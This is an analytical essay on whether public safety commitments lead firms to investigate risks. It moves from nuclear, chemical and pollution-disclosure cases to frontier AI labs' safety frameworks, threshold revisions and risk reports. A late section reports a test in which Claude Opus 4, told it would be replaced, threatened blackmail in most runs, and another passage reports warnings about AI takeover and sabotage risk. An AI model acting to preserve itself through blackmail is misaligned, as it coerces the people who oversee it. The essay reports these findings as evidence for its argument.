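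In September 2026, a panel of outside lawyers confirmed that Chubu had manipulated earthquake safety data. The panel found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 assessments, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). Chubu withdrew its restart application, and its president and chairman resigned. Neither was directly linked to the manipulation, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026), but senior managers had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the team for delays.

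*浜岡再稼働 申請取り下げ* (2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper Shimbun Akahata, quotes passages in which the panel also described how staff justified themselves. Staff thought that the plant was safe regardless, that the regulator's objections were unconvincing and that the reactors had to restart soon. The first belief resembles TEPCO's assumption that safety was already established. But nothing in these accounts shows that staff were protecting a promise to the public, and the pressure to restart is enough to explain why they began.

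After the regulator started asking questions in May 2025, Chubu collected and rewrote data in 69 of the 225 cases under investigation, in what looks like an attempt to avoid contradiction. The regulator's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said he suspected a cover-up. Chubu had vouched for its method for years, and accurate records would have shown that its description of the method was false.

Hamaoka is also a rare case that came to light without an accident. The regulator had broadly accepted Chubu's figures in 2023 and learned of the manipulation only because an outsider tipped it off in February 2025.

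## When a public commitment makes a firm look harder for risks

The tip-off about Hamaoka was useful partly because Chubu Electric had described its method, so the regulator had something to check. A public statement about safety can therefore help expose a firm that neglects a risk, and it may also give people inside the firm a reason to investigate.

An engineer who wants money for a study usually has to persuade a manager who has other uses for it. If the chief executive has publicly promised to monitor the risk, the engineer can quote the promise, and a manager who refuses has to explain why the firm should break it. Journalists, investors and new employees also learn from the promise what to ask about, and a firm that promised to collect data and has none looks worse than one that promised nothing. In the worked example of testing, a large enough penalty for selling an untested product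 made testing worthwhile again, and a public promise to test could create such a penalty without a court.

Self-persuasion might help too. The debaters came to believe the side they had to argue, so a manager who spends a year telling people that the firm looks for faults may start to believe it should.

### Statements that run ahead of practice

Researchers who study corporate social responsibility call a statement of ideals that a firm does not yet live up to "aspirational talk". In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued that such talk can improve what firms do. They treated talk as a form of action, as when saying "I promise" creates an obligation. On this view, a gap between a firm's words and its conduct is not necessarily bad, because people who notice it may press the firm to close it.

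Lisa Koep interviewed social responsibility managers in Britain, Ireland and the United States, and found some support for this. According to Emerald Publishing, which published her research, public statements prompted action inside firms, and one executive called them a "commitment device". But these managers' jobs include making such statements, so they have an incentive to think the statements matter.

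A firm can also keep talking for years without changing. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) accepts that ambitious talk at first draws attention and scrutiny from a firm's own members, but argues that if managers only keep repeating it, tension builds and people disengage. Both articles are theoretical, so neither can show how often talk changes practice.

The theory also concerns promises to improve, and most of the statements in the disaster cases were not of that kind. A firm that says it will halve its accidents has admitted to having them, so a study that finds more does not contradict it. Merck's claim about Vioxx and Boeing's about the 737 MAX described the products as they already were, which meant that bad news contradicted them.

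### Responsible Care before outside audits

Responsible Care, a programme in the US chemical industry, offers a rare chance to compare firms that made a commitment with firms that did not. Public confidence in chemical companies fell in the 1980s, most notably after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, created the programme and required all its members to take part. They promised to follow more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, process safety and emergency planning. These were process assurances, so a firm had to keep reducing its waste, for instance, but could decide by how much. Each firm also graded its own progress, and the association had never expelled one for doing badly.

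King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the Responsible Care programme with other chemical firms, using 1987–1996 emissions reports from 3,606 plants. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and calculated whether each plant emitted more or less than normal for its size and line of business. Members tended to be dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began. They then improved no faster than the others, and in the simpler comparisons more slowly.

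A stricter analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between firms, found no significant effect. It relied on firms that joined or left the programme, and membership grew only from 130 to 160 firms. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme had slowed its members down, but more confident that it had not sped them up.

The study has an important weakness here, because a programme that made firms look harder for leaks could appear to have failed. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more accurately than other firms, which would have made members look dirtier. If members also became better at finding leaks each year, their reported emissions would have fallen more slowly than their real ones.

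Serious accidents are much harder to overlook or leave out of a report. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 2,963 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Membership reduced these by 2.99 a year for every 100 plants, or 69 per cent.

To reach that estimate, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had to separate the programme's effect from the kind of firm that joined it. They used regulatory pressure over pollution, which made firms more likely to join, and assumed that it did not affect accidents in any other way. But a firm under scrutiny for pollution might also become more careful about explosions. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter as large. Matching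 can't account for unmeasured differences between firms, but both methods suggest that a process commitment without outside audits can make plants safer.

Accidents fell, but pollution did not improve. One possible reason is that an explosion damages the firm's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people, who may never trace it to the firm.

Responsible Care also seems to have helped the chemical industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to other firms after the programme began. Members could benefit from this whether or not they had reduced their emissions.

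### What changed after 2005

When the student newspaper Duke Chronicle (2002) reported King and Lenox's findings, the association replied that it had already replaced its old codes. From 2005 it required members to have independent auditors certify their headquarters and a sample of their plants, and to renew the certificate every three years.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with other firms before and after this change, using data from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. They found no discernible effect on emissions. An earlier draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) had found a fall, which suggests that the result depends on the method of analysis. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied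 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant change in accidents either. Serious accidents are rare, though, so even a study of this size could miss a modest improvement.

These studies measure the effect of adding audits, not the effect of the whole programme. According to the 2013 draft, laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of the activities in the original programme by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988. Members and non-members therefore had to do many of the same things, which left less for auditors to improve.

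The programme now publishes some unwelcome results. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reported that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants had risen by 2 per cent since 2017, and noted that more plants were reporting. The 2025 edition reported a 6 per cent fall. But it also replaced total emissions of sulphur and nitrogen oxides with emissions intensity (emissions relative to output), so readers can't tell from the two leaflets whether total emissions of these gases rose or fell during the year.

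### Compulsory publication of toxic releases

King and Lenox could study Responsible Care only because a 1986 law required US manufacturers to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. The EPA publishes these reports in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory. This disclosure exposes a firm to questions about what it does next, much as a promise does.

According to Graham and Miller's *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (2001), the requirement made executives add up the releases from all their plants, often for the first time, and sign the result. In 1985 Congressman Henry Waxman had estimated that industry released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and companies denounced the figure as paranoid. Their own first reports totaled 2.7 billion pounds, more than 30 times as much.

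Reported releases then fell by 46 per cent between 1988 and 1999. Fung and O'Rourke, in *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up*, credited the inventory with a striking success and argued that it worked by directing public pressure at the worst polluters. Graham and Miller were more cautious, describing executives who mainly wanted to get their company off the next list of top polluters, which favoured quick fixes over new production processes. The lists ranked companies by the weight of their releases and ignored toxicity, so a firm could improve its position without making anyone much safer.

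Graham and Miller cite a study which found that half the reductions in reported waste between 1991 and 1994 came from changes in how firms counted or described waste, rather than from producing less of it. For example, a plant might reclassify a recycling activity as part of the production process, which it did not have to report. New counting methods could also raise the figures. When the paper industry changed its method for methanol, some mills' reported emissions rose tenfold.

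Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared firms' emissions reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that the readings did not always confirm large reported drops. They also checked whether the figures followed a pattern common in large data sets, in which more numbers begin with 1 than with 2, more with 2 than with 3, and so on. For lead and nitric acid, the monitor readings followed this pattern but the firms' figures did not, which suggests that the reports were inaccurate. This does not prove falsification, because careless estimates could also break the pattern. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) later found signs that reports on lead had become more accurate.

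Reporting thresholds caused another problem. A plant that uses less than a certain amount of a chemical need not report it, so its releases can disappear from the database even though they continue. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that this could account for up to 40 per cent of the reported decline in releases in Massachusetts.

But some of the decline was real. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, found that oil refineries had become much cleaner since 1987. Much of this was a by-product of ordinary regulation of other air pollutants, because the equipment that removes them also removes toxic chemicals. Bui thought public disclosure had probably helped mainly by giving state and local governments the information to impose stricter rules.

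Toxic releases therefore probably fell by less than companies reported, and publication probably caused only part of the fall. There is a stronger case that publication made firms investigate, since the first totals were much larger than anyone had expected. But it made them investigate only what they had to report. The law did not require them to study the chemicals' effects on people, and many of the listed chemicals remained poorly understood.

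### Monsanto's 90 per cent pledge

Monsanto, the chemical company, promised to cut its toxic air emissions worldwide by 90 per cent between 1987 and the end of 1992. Holmes (1991) reported that its plants already met federal standards, and that an executive explained the company's approach by saying it needed the public's trust to operate.

Monsanto later said that it had met the worldwide goal, but had achieved only 81 per cent in the United States. Publishing the American figure counts in its favour, because the pledge didn't require a separate one. However, both figures are the company's own, and their starting point is 1987, the inventory's first year. Bui says the data for that year are widely considered unreliable. If Monsanto overestimated its 1987 emissions, the goal would have been easier to reach.

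The Los Angeles Times' *Environmentalists List Top Polluters* reported that a campaign group had ranked Monsanto's plant in Alvin, Texas, as the worst polluter in the country, with 206.5 million pounds of releases in 1989. The same group credited Monsanto with taking real action. The two judgements are compatible because Monsanto's pledge covered only air, while the newspaper's national total almost certainly included waste that companies put underground, on land or in water. The newspaper said that the chemicals went into the atmosphere, but its total was more than twice the inventory's first total for air.

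Monsanto had to keep tracking emissions at its plants to know whether it was meeting the pledge. This affected its internal investigation only narrowly, and the inventory already required much of the tracking in the United States. The pledge gave Monsanto a reason to learn how much it released, but no reason to learn how those emissions might affect people who breathed them, which is consistent with its objections to the EPA's toxicity tests.

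One company's record cannot show what it would have done without a pledge. The government's 33/50 programme allows a better comparison, because it asked many firms to promise to cut certain chemicals, with targets of 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. The EPA reports that 236 of the first 600 companies invited committed. Anyone could follow the results in the inventory. Researchers still disagree about whether these firms cut their pollution more than they would have done anyway, according to the 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues.

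### The conditions under which commitments help

In theory, promises about process encourage more investigation than promises about outcomes, which is one attraction of AI labs' voluntary commitments. The accident study fits this idea, but Monsanto's pledge does not, since it was about an outcome and still required the company to measure its emissions. Monsanto began by admitting a problem, so its pledge worked differently from a claim that a product is safe.

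But a target of this kind can discourage investigation later. Suppose a firm emitted 100 tonnes in the base year and has kept a promise to cut this to 10. An engineer then suspects that a leak has been releasing another 5 tonnes a year all along. If she confirms it, the firm will have gone from 105 tonnes to 15, a cut of 86 per cent, and will have broken its promise. If she had found and stopped the leak before the deadline, it would have counted towards the cut. The firm therefore has good reason to search thoroughly at the start, but much less once it has announced success.

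Outside checks should also help, since they make it harder for a firm to make a promise without acting on it. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". They contrasted Responsible Care with a programme run by the US nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute twice gave the government regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The scholar Joseph Rees judged the programme highly successful, but noted that it covered few companies and that they faced little competition.

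There was no clear improvement after 2005, even though Responsible Care had gained outside auditors by then. The auditors certified that a firm had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, not that its emissions were low, so a firm with modest goals could pass. An outside check is likely to be most useful when the outsider can examine the risk itself and has some power over a firm that ignores it.

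It should also matter whether reporting a bad result keeps a firm's commitment or breaks it. But companies may be reluctant to report high emissions even when doing so obeys the law, as it does under the inventory. The Colorado Sun (2021) reported that companies in Colorado had revised their emissions figures after the state passed a law that applied only to plants above certain thresholds. Rebecca Curry, a lawyer for an environmental group, complained that a company could in effect decide, "Oh I don't want to be covered by that legislation."

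The revisions may have been correct, because many of the original figures were rough estimates. The reports still counted as complying with the law, but a high figure now brought extra duties, so firms had a reason to look harder for overestimates than for underestimates. A company that rechecks a figure only when it brings extra duties will mostly find errors that make it too high.

Campaigners responded by proposing to drop the thresholds and cover, among others, any company that had ever reported releasing benzene, which causes cancer. This would stop companies from escaping the law by revising their figures. But a company that had measured its benzene and reported a trace would face the new duties, while a similar company that had never measured it might not.

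## What frontier AI labs have promised and how it affects their own research

Under their safety frameworks, frontier AI labs take on extra duties only if their own tests show that a model has crossed a threshold. This gives them an incentive much like the one Colorado's thresholds gave companies reporting toxic emissions. Labs have more room to avoid these duties than the Colorado companies did, because labs also choose the tests and can write and rewrite the thresholds.

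### Four kinds of promise

Some promises are about testing. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gave the White House a process assurance that their own staff and outsiders would attack their models to look for dangers, a practice called red-teaming.

In their safety frameworks, labs promise to take certain steps if a model becomes dangerous enough. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns AI that speeds up AI research. As Zinner explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic meets this threshold if it comes to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace at which its models improve, and if automated research plausibly accounts for much of the change. A doubling means making two years' progress, at the earlier pace, in one year. A lab that reports crossing its own threshold has kept its promise,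 but it may then have to put in place the expensive safeguards it promised the public.

System cards and risk reports also contain conclusions about how dangerous a model is. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Of the statements labs make, these conclusions are the most similar to Merck's claims about Vioxx because a bad finding contradicts them directly, although the contradiction is less embarrassing if the lab has admitted uncertainty.

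The most general assurances come from executives and company documents. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed to sell shares, mentions its commitment to AI "safety and responsibility". It states that the company's legal purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Hardly any test result could contradict a statement this broad, so it should have little effect on what the lab studies.

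OpenAI and Google have frameworks too, but much of the detailed evidence is about Anthropic because it let an outside evaluator read its private documents. This is another biased sample, since critics can find less about a lab that gives outsiders no access.

### The White House commitments

Sixteen companies eventually signed the White House commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about three-quarters of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

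OpenAI scored 83 per cent, Anthropic 80 and Google 77. The average was 53 per cent, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. They averaged 17 per cent on this, and 11 companies scored zero. Every company described what its models could do, which it would probably have done anyway to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks they had promised to cover.

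These scores measure disclosure, so a company that tested its models thoroughly but published nothing would score zero. A company may also have good security reasons for not describing how it protects its model weights. Scores can also be too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, several of them because they made no models that produce either.

The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, because it has no scores from before the companies signed. Researchers studying the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme could compare members with non-members over many years. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report six months after making a commitment, partly to show what they had done differently because of it.

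### Disputes over publishing at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Former employees' complaints about labs mostly concern publishing. Limits on publishing can eventually also affect what a lab investigates, because a researcher who expects to be unable to publish a result has less reason to begin the study.

Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, left in October 2024. He wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its output from so many angles, that it was "hard for me to publish on all the topics that are important to me" (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*). Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding his team, which worked on readiness for more advanced AI, and moving its staff to other teams. Brundage also said that some limits on publishing were reasonable in a company and that he had helped write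 OpenAI's. His remarks are good evidence that review was tight, but they are weak evidence of why OpenAI tightened it, since any famous firm would check papers carefully.

In December 2025, WIRED alleged that OpenAI had grown "more guarded" about publishing negative findings from its economists, such as data on jobs that AI might replace, according to Gizmodo's summary. At least two of the economists had left. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that one of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. The team's head reported to OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, a former political adviser known for damage control. The team had recently published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

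OpenAI replied that its economists still publish rigorous analysis. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits* also describes a memo that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote after Cunningham left. Kwon argued that the company should build solutions to the problems of AI as well as identify them. The memo may have been an ordinary request for useful work, but it could also have discouraged economists from studying problems that OpenAI had no way to solve.

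Politics is a better explanation than competition or security for holding back research on jobs. OpenAI wants favourable laws, and forecasts of mass unemployment could turn legislators against it even if it had never said anything reassuring about jobs. A list of threatened occupations would not help a rival build a model or a criminal misuse one. The evidence is limited, however, because WIRED relied on four people familiar with the matter, and Cunningham's message is evidence of what he believed rather than what his managers intended.

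Competition better explains Google DeepMind's limits on publishing research. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing seven current and former researchers, that the lab had made it harder to publish and now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Former staff said it was most reluctant to release papers that would help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. One said it had blocked a paper showing Gemini to be less capable or less safe than OpenAI's GPT-4.

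The same person said DeepMind had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation. A lab that only wanted to protect its own image would have no reason to block that paper. Someone close to DeepMind told the newspaper that the lab does not block papers about security vulnerabilities and regularly publishes them. The six-month delay looks like an attempt to keep a lead over rivals. That motive would not explain permanently blocking an unfavourable comparison, but one anonymous former employee's account is weak evidence that this happened.

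No one in these accounts said that the lab had refused to run a safety test. The accounts resemble those of Meta employees, who described research continuing under closer legal control.

### Thresholds that changed as models approached them

A lab that expects a model to cross a threshold can avoid the consequences by changing its framework. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous abilities its framework tracked. The company had rated several models "medium" for persuasion, and the old framework barred it from releasing any model rated higher. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as rules against using its models for political campaigning.

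Anthropic lists nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, counting version 3.4. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under stricter safeguards. It narrowed the range of insiders those safeguards had to stop from stealing the model. A year later, version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

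The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. The old policy set out the safeguards that each level of capability would require and committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not keep the risk acceptable (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the result "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

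Competition is a plausible reason for this change, since a lab that pauses alone loses customers and may only hand the lead to a less careful rival. Labs may also have an innocent reason to change a rule when a model gets close to it, because they wrote the early thresholds before anyone knew how to measure the relevant abilities, and staff may not notice that a rule is badly drafted until they have to apply it. But experience should reveal rules that are too loose as well as rules that are too strict, so learning would be a poor explanation if nearly all of a lab's late changes made its duties lighter. Outsiders can check this for Anthropic, which publishes marked-up copies of most of its recent revisions.

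The February policy also added regular risk reports, some with outside reviews. Anthropic in effect replaced part of a promise to stop with promises to investigate and report. In the economic model of testing, a firm is more willing to look for bad results when finding them would harm the firm less. A lab that doesn't have to pause after crossing a threshold can more easily admit crossing it, but the admission also protects the public less.

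### Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration

Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI was speeding up the company's research, but "by less than a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

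METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. However, METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold meant as an early warning. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

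The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. METR later estimated a related trend in benchmark scores at 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the 1.97 figure was about as uncertain, the true acceleration had nearly an even chance of being above 2. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would reduce that chance, but not enough to make "less than 2" a safe summary.

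Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold also depends on how much of the speed-up comes from AI. Anthropic was fairly confident that other factors had caused the acceleration in 2025, though it thought its models had since helped to sustain the faster pace. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. METR's criticism was therefore mainly about how Anthropic had publicly described a close judgement.

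The company's later statements changed quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Public risk report | Acceleration is below a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | First share filing | It might notice a large acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and has missed an acceleration before |
| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, but the assessment is uncertain |
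| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold |

Anthropic based the November determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. This is consistent with the previous day's system card, which was about one model. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications". Its plans for this situation include recording all critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for security threats.

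The August wording may be a case where an assurance affected how staff classified a risk. Estimates of 1.97 and 2.03 are practically the same, but only the second crosses the threshold, so a lab that would rather not cross it has a reason to prefer the lower figure. No published document shows that anyone at Anthropic reasoned this way, and the wording did match the central estimate. Competition and security don't explain the choice of wording well, since a rival learns as much from "less than two" as from "roughly two". Legal caution doesn't explain it well either, since a cautious lawyer would probably have wanted to publish the doubts in the private version.

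Anthropic's commercial interests were also mixed. Faster research worries regulators, but Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) describes using AI to build better AI as the company's core business plan. Anthropic told investors that rivals would beat it if it failed to do this. Merck, by contrast, had no comparable reason to welcome evidence that Vioxx caused heart attacks.

The case is also evidence against strategic ignorance, because Anthropic measured the risk. From August to October it gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff. Most of METR's team concluded from this evidence that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.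 It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase.

Readers cannot check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it did so because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive.

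Competition is a convincing explanation for these redactions. A company trying to protect its August report would have wanted to suppress METR's conclusions, but METR was free to publish them, including its criticism of the report. The redactions still matter now that Anthropic has met its threshold by forecast, because outsiders cannot see the forecasts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report and the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

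### What a reassuring test result is worth

Labs often justify releasing a model by reporting that it did badly at something dangerous, such as helping to make a biological weapon. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website assessing AI labs on safety, argued that these reports mostly fail to support the labs' claims. Models often did well on the tests, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seldom explained why the results still meant the models were safe. He also thought the labs were not trying hard enough to get the best performance out of their models, and had published too little for outsiders to tell how much this mattered.

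An example with invented numbers shows how a weak test can mislead. Suppose a model solves a dangerous problem in one attempt out of five. A lab that gives it one attempt per problem will report a success rate of 20 per cent. A criminal who can make ten independent attempts and recognise a correct answer will succeed 89 per cent of the time. Better instructions or tools might raise the criminal's success rate further. The lab has reported its result accurately, but its figure is lower because it put less effort into getting the model to succeed.

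Small drug trials can miss a danger, as the early trials of Vioxx did, but statisticians can calculate how many patients a trial needs to detect a given increase in heart attacks. Nobody has an equally good way to calculate how hard a lab must try to get a model to show an ability before concluding that the model lacks it. A lab may run a weak test just to save time and money, and if it has already told customers its models are safe, it has one more reason to accept the result.

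Labs can reasonably answer that they keep some details secret for security. A full account of a biological weapons test might show readers which steps are hard and how to get help with them. This justifies leaving out the questions and the model's answers, but not the number of attempts the model had or the score that would have worried the lab.

METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report is stronger evidence, because METR had seen unpublished material. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that there was little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The argument relied on nonpublic evidence and a survey, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought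 the argument overlooked the danger of AI greatly accelerating research before AI could fully automate it. Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR also reviewed the expected changes.

By October, staff surveys seemed to err in the other direction. In informal polls at Anthropic, employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated that the company was improving its models only about twice as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, partly because employees were judging their own speed and not the company's progress. Surveys can therefore make a risk look larger or smaller than it is, which is a reason to distrust them but not to assume that labs choose them to look safe.

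Labs also run out of tests that a model can fail. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review aimed at security specialists, notes that the company's best tests of automated research had become saturated, meaning models scored too near the top for the tests to distinguish them. Once a test is saturated, the lab can no longer use it to show that a model is safe, though a high score does not prove that the model is dangerous. Anthropic still rated this risk "low", but with less confidence than before.

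### Unflattering results and public warnings

Labs also publish results that make their models look bad. In May 2025, on the day it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that the model had attempted blackmail in a test. The model read invented emails revealing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In 84 per cent of runs, it threatened to expose the affair.

In October 2025, as practice for future reporting duties, Anthropic estimated the risk that its models, acting on their own, would contribute to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called this risk "very low, but not fully negligible", and the company published the report with two reviews, one of them by METR. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing the wrong aims) in high-stakes settings from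 "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Some of these admissions were more embarrassing for Anthropic than others. The blackmail test was an artificial scenario that left the model few options, and Anthropic had never promised that its models would behave well in every such test. The August report disclosed something more awkward, an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for requests about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had vouched for its safeguards, so disclosing this gap is better evidence of candour than disclosing the blackmail result. But nobody at the company noticed the gap for most of a year, which also suggests that Anthropic was not checking that safeguard very closely.

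Mowshowitz, who often criticises the labs, thought moderately better of Anthropic after reading its August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report* he wrote that he had expected mistakes at least as bad as the ones disclosed, but had not expected the company to disclose them all. His better opinion was conditional on Anthropic not having left out the worst ones.

Executives at AI labs also warn the public about their own technology, which aircraft makers and drug companies seldom do. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet (Ortutay, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 2026). In Anthropic's October share filing, 93 of 335 pages were about risks. These included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan,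 *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

Such warnings should make findings about the dangers of AI in general less awkward for a lab. If its researchers discover that advanced models can deceive people, they confirm what its chief executive has been saying. The same discovery about a model the lab has just rated low-risk is much more awkward, because it calls that rating into question. A lab may therefore study the dangers of future AI enthusiastically but be reluctant to look closely at the models it sells.

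A warning can also benefit the company that gives it. Saying that a product may soon be powerful enough to take over the internet advertises its power, and investors who have read 93 pages of risks will find it harder to complain later. This doesn't make the warnings insincere. Mowshowitz thought that the filing played down the danger because Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company. The filing was addressed to investors, and Anthropic may have been franker with other audiences.

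### Models that last a few months

An AI lab can replace a model before anyone learns much about its slower effects. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks after METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Mythos 5.1. By contrast, Boeing expects an airliner to fly for decades, and Merck sold Vioxx for more than five years. The trial that led Merck to withdraw Vioxx found no difference in heart attacks for the first 18 months, and an AI model may be obsolete within that time.

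Short model lifetimes also leave little time for testing before release. METR had ten business days to try Mythos 5.1, and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores. In 2024 OpenAI gave its staff nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, according to sources who spoke to Fortune. Competition explains these deadlines even without public assurances, just as competition with Airbus explains much of Boeing's haste. But a lab that announces a release date has made a public promise, though not one about safety, and a bad test result could force the lab to break it.

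Replacing models so often has one advantage. Once a lab has withdrawn a model, evidence that it was dangerous will cost the lab few sales, so the lab has less to lose by studying that model. The results could still be useful, because a lab usually builds its next model with similar methods. But that similarity also means a serious fault in the old model would cast doubt on the new one, so the lab may prefer not to find it.

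Releases are also a poor guide to which models are in use. Axios reported in August that Anthropic had an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that it did not plan to release. A promise to test models before release would not cover such a model, even if hundreds of employees used it to build the next one. Anthropic did discuss Model 2 in its risk report, which a promise about releases would not have required. Omitting it would have affected estimates of acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

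## What the law on safety statements does to a lab's incentive to test

California now requires large AI labs to report to the state on the dangers of models they use only internally, such as Anthropic's Model 2. Every three months they must submit a summary of "any assessment" of whether that use could cause a catastrophe, so a lab that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise.

Whether a law on safety statements encourages testing depends largely on what it punishes. It may punish any false statement, only statements the lab knew were false, or the lab's failure to check whether they were true. It also matters whether the lab has to run tests or only disclose those it has already run, who can enforce the law, and how much a violation costs.

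### California and New York

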